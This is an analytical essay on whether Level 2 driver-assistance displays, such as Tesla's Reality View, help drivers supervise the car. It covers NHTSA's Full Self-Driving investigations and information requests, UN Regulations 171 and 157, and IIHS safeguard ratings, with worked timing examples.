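Drivers can expand Tesla's Reality View to fill the whole central screen. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'*, objects that Tesla wants drivers to watch it "instead of paying attention to reality". This is an argument, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because the picture is attractive and constantly moving, and drivers have to look away from the road to see it.

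A driver watching Reality View is at least looking at a version of the street, unlike a driver choosing music, and can see traffic beside and behind the car. Nedelea thinks the display gives drivers a much better idea of what is around the car and what it is about to do. But the picture lags slightly behind the road, and the driver can't compare the two while looking at the display. The car's successes may also encourage longer glances at the display by giving drivers a reason to watch the road less. In the test drive that Nedelea describes, for example, Merritt said the car braked for someone running across its path before he had seen them.

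Researchers could measure the problem by recording drivers' glances on the same roads with Reality View, with the older simplified picture and with only a map. The important figures would be the length of the longest glances and how many of them happened near pedestrians, junctions and parked vehicles, because an average that included driving on empty motorways would hide these glances.

Designers who favour windscreen overlays reply that the driver can see the graphics without looking down. Haeuslschmid and colleagues chose a head-up display because it lets people switch their attention between the road and the graphics faster. This is consistent with Colley, Eder and colleagues' finding that windscreen marks lowered mental effort. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers also steered better after a takeover when the request appeared on a head-up display than when it appeared lower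 down. But those drivers were busy with something else and were asked to take over, so the result doesn't show that an overlay helps anyone notice a silent failure.

Drivers can also keep their eyes on the road without paying attention to it, like the Swedish drivers who hit a rubbish bag while looking at it. An overlay makes attention harder to measure, because a driver looking at a mark on the van is facing almost the same way as one looking at the gap beside it. Eye trackers also have errors, which *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) proposes to measure by having drivers look at the number plates of named vehicles. An error of two degrees corresponds to 2.1 m at a distance of 60 m, about the width of the van.

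Marks in front of the driver's eyes can also draw attention away from the road. One person who uploaded a video for Jansen and colleagues wrote that the flashing and blinking was distracting, and that they had noticed some cars and pedestrians a little later because of it.

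## What regulators require vehicles to show

A carmaker can sell a Level 2 display without testing whether it helps drivers supervise. European countries and many others approve new types of car before sale, under technical rules agreed at the United Nations. In the United States, no federal safety standard lists what a Level 2 car must show its driver, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, can investigate cars already on the road and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. American expectations about displays therefore come largely from investigations, and NHTSA's questions to Tesla show in detail what it thinks a supervising driver needs.

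### Red lights and opposing lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving that covers about 2.9 million cars. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports. Of these, 44 are complaints to the regulator, and the rest are news stories and crash reports that companies have to file. Fourteen of the 58 reports involved a crash or fire. Twenty-three people were injured and nobody died.

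Most reports describe a car that drove into an intersection against a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic, for example by crossing a double yellow line. A smaller number describe cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

Some people who complained about red lights said the car had not detected the light correctly or had displayed it wrongly. Some also said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA received similar complaints about the wrong-lane manoeuvres. These are allegations, and the document doesn't state how many drivers made them. But NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether unexpected inputs from the system "forestall the driver's supervision".

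At least some of the cars that ran a red light had first come to a complete stop. This failure is hard to supervise because a driver who has just seen the car stop correctly has reason to relax. If the car then pulls away at 2 m/s², a driver who notices at once, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² stops it 3 m past the line. A driver who takes two seconds longer to notice stops it 16 m past the line, probably in the path of crossing traffic. Showing the planned path across the junction before the car moves could save those two seconds if the driver is looking.

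### Accurate, conspicuous and timely

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The number of complaints had risen from 44 in October. Newsday describes the rise as 58 to 62, but its figure of 58 is the October total, which included crash reports and news stories.

NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect matters more for displays. It covers cases in which the system may have broken a traffic law "or" did not give the driver adequate indications or warnings of its intended driving responses. Under a literal reading, poor indication could be a defect by itself. However, every example that follows is a traffic violation, such as running a red light or entering a road in the wrong direction, so NHTSA may mean only that a missing indication makes a violation worse. The investigation has to settle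 which reading is correct.

NHTSA considers, among other things, whether indications are "accurate, conspicuous and sufficiently timely" for a driver to supervise safely and intervene. A display could meet one of these criteria without the others. When a car plans to pull out around a van, a display that shows its path ending behind the van is inaccurate. A path that bends by 3 mm on a small map is accurate but hardly conspicuous to someone watching the street. A path that bends only when the car is already crossing the centre line appears too late.

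NHTSA doesn't specify how many seconds of notice a display must give the driver. This seems right, because the notice a driver needs depends on speed, but it means a carmaker can't know in advance whether its display will pass.

### One timeline for the car and the driver

For every incident that involves a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline should record what the software computed alongside what the car indicated to the driver.

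| What the software computed | What the driver was shown | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How it classified traffic lights, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right | What the car indicated about them, and how | The driver saw a different light or lane from the one the software was using |
| The planned manoeuvre and target lane | What the car indicated about the plan, and how | The driver had a wrong idea of the next manoeuvre, or none |
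| Faults and degraded states | Alerts and warnings | The driver didn't know that the system was struggling |

Tesla has to add the driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs, whether the car detected hands on the wheel, and how it classified the driver's attention.

Putting all this on one clock can expose problems that separate records would hide. Suppose the car plans to stop behind the van, but changes its plan 2.5 seconds before it pulls out across a solid line. The path on the screen bends 0.4 seconds after the plan changes, which gives the driver 2.1 seconds' notice. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, that leaves 0.6 seconds to see the change and understand it. Viewed separately, the screen recording would show a correct path and the driving log would show a late reaction.

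NHTSA also asks Tesla to list every indication, alert or warning that the car gives when it does something that may break a traffic law, with the delay after detection, the duration and a picture of each visual alert as the driver would see it. Another question covers conflicts between the system's indications and its planned driving responses, which are in effect cases where the display misrepresents the car's next action. For each crash, Tesla must assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

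The timeline's perception entries cover lights, signs and lane markings, but not vans or pedestrians. The timeline also has no entry for forecasts, so investigators couldn't use it to tell whether the software expected the van to drive off. If the car stayed in its lane at a legal speed and hit someone who stepped out, the crash would not match any of the violations that NHTSA lists.

Another limitation is that the timelines cover crashes, so they show what drivers saw when supervision failed. To find out whether the display made a difference, investigators would need the same records for similar failures that drivers caught in time. NHTSA has also asked for any videos and recordings of the centre display for the other reports, which might allow a rough comparison.

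### Tesla's answers

According to Newsday, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This is relevant to who is responsible, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's question. A driver can know that they must intervene when the car makes a mistake and still have no way of knowing that the car is about to leave a red light.

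Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons for requesting more time. A keyword search of Tesla's records had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, and staff still had 8,313 to check by hand, at about 300 a day. For the most detailed questions, including the timelines, Tesla expected to process only 10 incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline for most questions to 23 February. NHTSA reports that in March it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and design changes.

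NHTSA then moved the deadline for the timelines to 17 April. Its memo of 20 March refers to "agreed upon data", to be delivered in stages, with written narratives for incidents where those data are not available. The two sides had therefore negotiated what Tesla would provide, and the timelines may not contain every entry NHTSA requested in its December letter. NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's answers or announced a conclusion. For now, the letter shows what NHTSA wants to know about a display, but Tesla is under no new obligation to change one.

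### Warnings when the cameras can't see

A separate investigation covers how Tesla's FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. In the crashes NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system did not detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each crash, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

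In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla new questions about nine crashes. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. NHTSA asks Tesla to recreate what the car's screen would have displayed before and during each crash, and to draw the planned path with the relevant road users. Unlike the December timeline, the recreation would cover the van. If it showed an empty lane where a vehicle was standing, investigators would know that a driver looking at the display could have seen the failure.

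Graphics software can easily recreate a picture that it draws from a stored list of objects. But Reality View generates its picture by removing noise, so a second run could produce a slightly different scene unless Tesla had stored the noise or the video itself.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A driver watching the road is much more likely to miss a silent yellow message. But false alarms are a reason to make such alerts gentler. If low sun impairs the cameras badly enough to matter on 10 of 1,000 trips, an alert that sounds on 9 of those 10 and on 5 percent of the others will give about 50 false alarms along with the 9 real ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene, and what trade-offs it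 made to reduce false detections of poor visibility.

An alert about dazzled cameras describes the system's status and doesn't identify the van or the pedestrian. It would still be useful to a driver approaching them if it came before the last 37 m, because the driver could take over without knowing what the car had missed.

Several of the questions concern what drivers believe before they set off. NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla must also assess how well drivers understand the system's limits in poor visibility. NHTSA is therefore treating drivers' misunderstanding as something a carmaker can cause and should measure. On 6 August, it again gave Tesla more time for part of its response.

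### Approval under UN rules

Bocharov's (2021) presentation of the principles for driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for Level 2 features, included a requirement that the system give the driver enough information to supervise its assistance. This requirement could justify showing almost anything, including the planned path, but it doesn't mention detections, forecasts or plans. An approval authority therefore has to judge what information is enough for a particular car.

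UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force on 22 September 2024. Under such rules, a driver who has to start or confirm a lane change learns of the plan from the request for confirmation. If the system starts the manoeuvre itself, the driver needs some other notice.

A request to confirm the move around the van would work best if it came early. Suppose the car needs three seconds to move out smoothly. At 50 km/h, it has to begin 42 m before the van, so a request that appears at 60 m leaves the driver 1.3 seconds to read it, check the oncoming lane and answer. If the driver doesn't answer, the car can still stop 5 m short of the van by braking at about 2.6 m/s². The request is a good safeguard against unexpected swerves towards oncoming traffic, but it doesn't help if the car is going to squeeze past in its own lane at full speed, since there is no lane change to confirm.

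A later version of the regulation relaxes this safeguard. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the amendment was designed to allow systems that start manoeuvres themselves and systems that do not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. It took effect on 26 September 2025, according to the official Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025).

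However, GlobalAutoRegs reports that another adopted amendment removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres to prevent misreadings, because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving them. A related proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, deletes such a reference from the provisions on informing the driver. These changes probably apply to the original version of the regulation, where a reference could suggest that the manoeuvres were already allowed. A driver therefore can't assume that every car approved under Regulation 171 will ask before it changes lane.

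In 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft that extends the provisions on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres and strengthens those on driver monitoring, and sent it for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative warned that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The objection matters for displays because better monitoring can check that the driver is watching the road, but a driver who is watching still has to find out what the car will do next.

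### Status signals and safety ratings

UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping at Level 3, deals more with the handover to the driver than with the next manoeuvre. The car must show whether the system is on and signal any failure. When it needs the driver to take over, it must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It must also signal when it makes an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking harder than 5 m/s², and when it stops by itself because the driver hasn't responded.

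This suits a driver who is allowed to look away, but it would tell a supervising driver little. Neither a gentle stop behind the van, at 1.8 m/s², nor holding 50 km/h would need an emergency signal, so the status light would look the same in both cases. The regulation also limits the system to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, so the car should not be using it on the street with the van.

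Safety ratings can push carmakers to do more than the law requires. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, began rating the safeguards of partial automation in March 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor and only one acceptable. Most of its criteria concern whether the car checks and holds the driver's attention, but one requires the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change. A car that waited for the driver's confirmation before pulling out around the van would meet that criterion, even if it gave the driver no sign that it had failed to detect the pedestrian.
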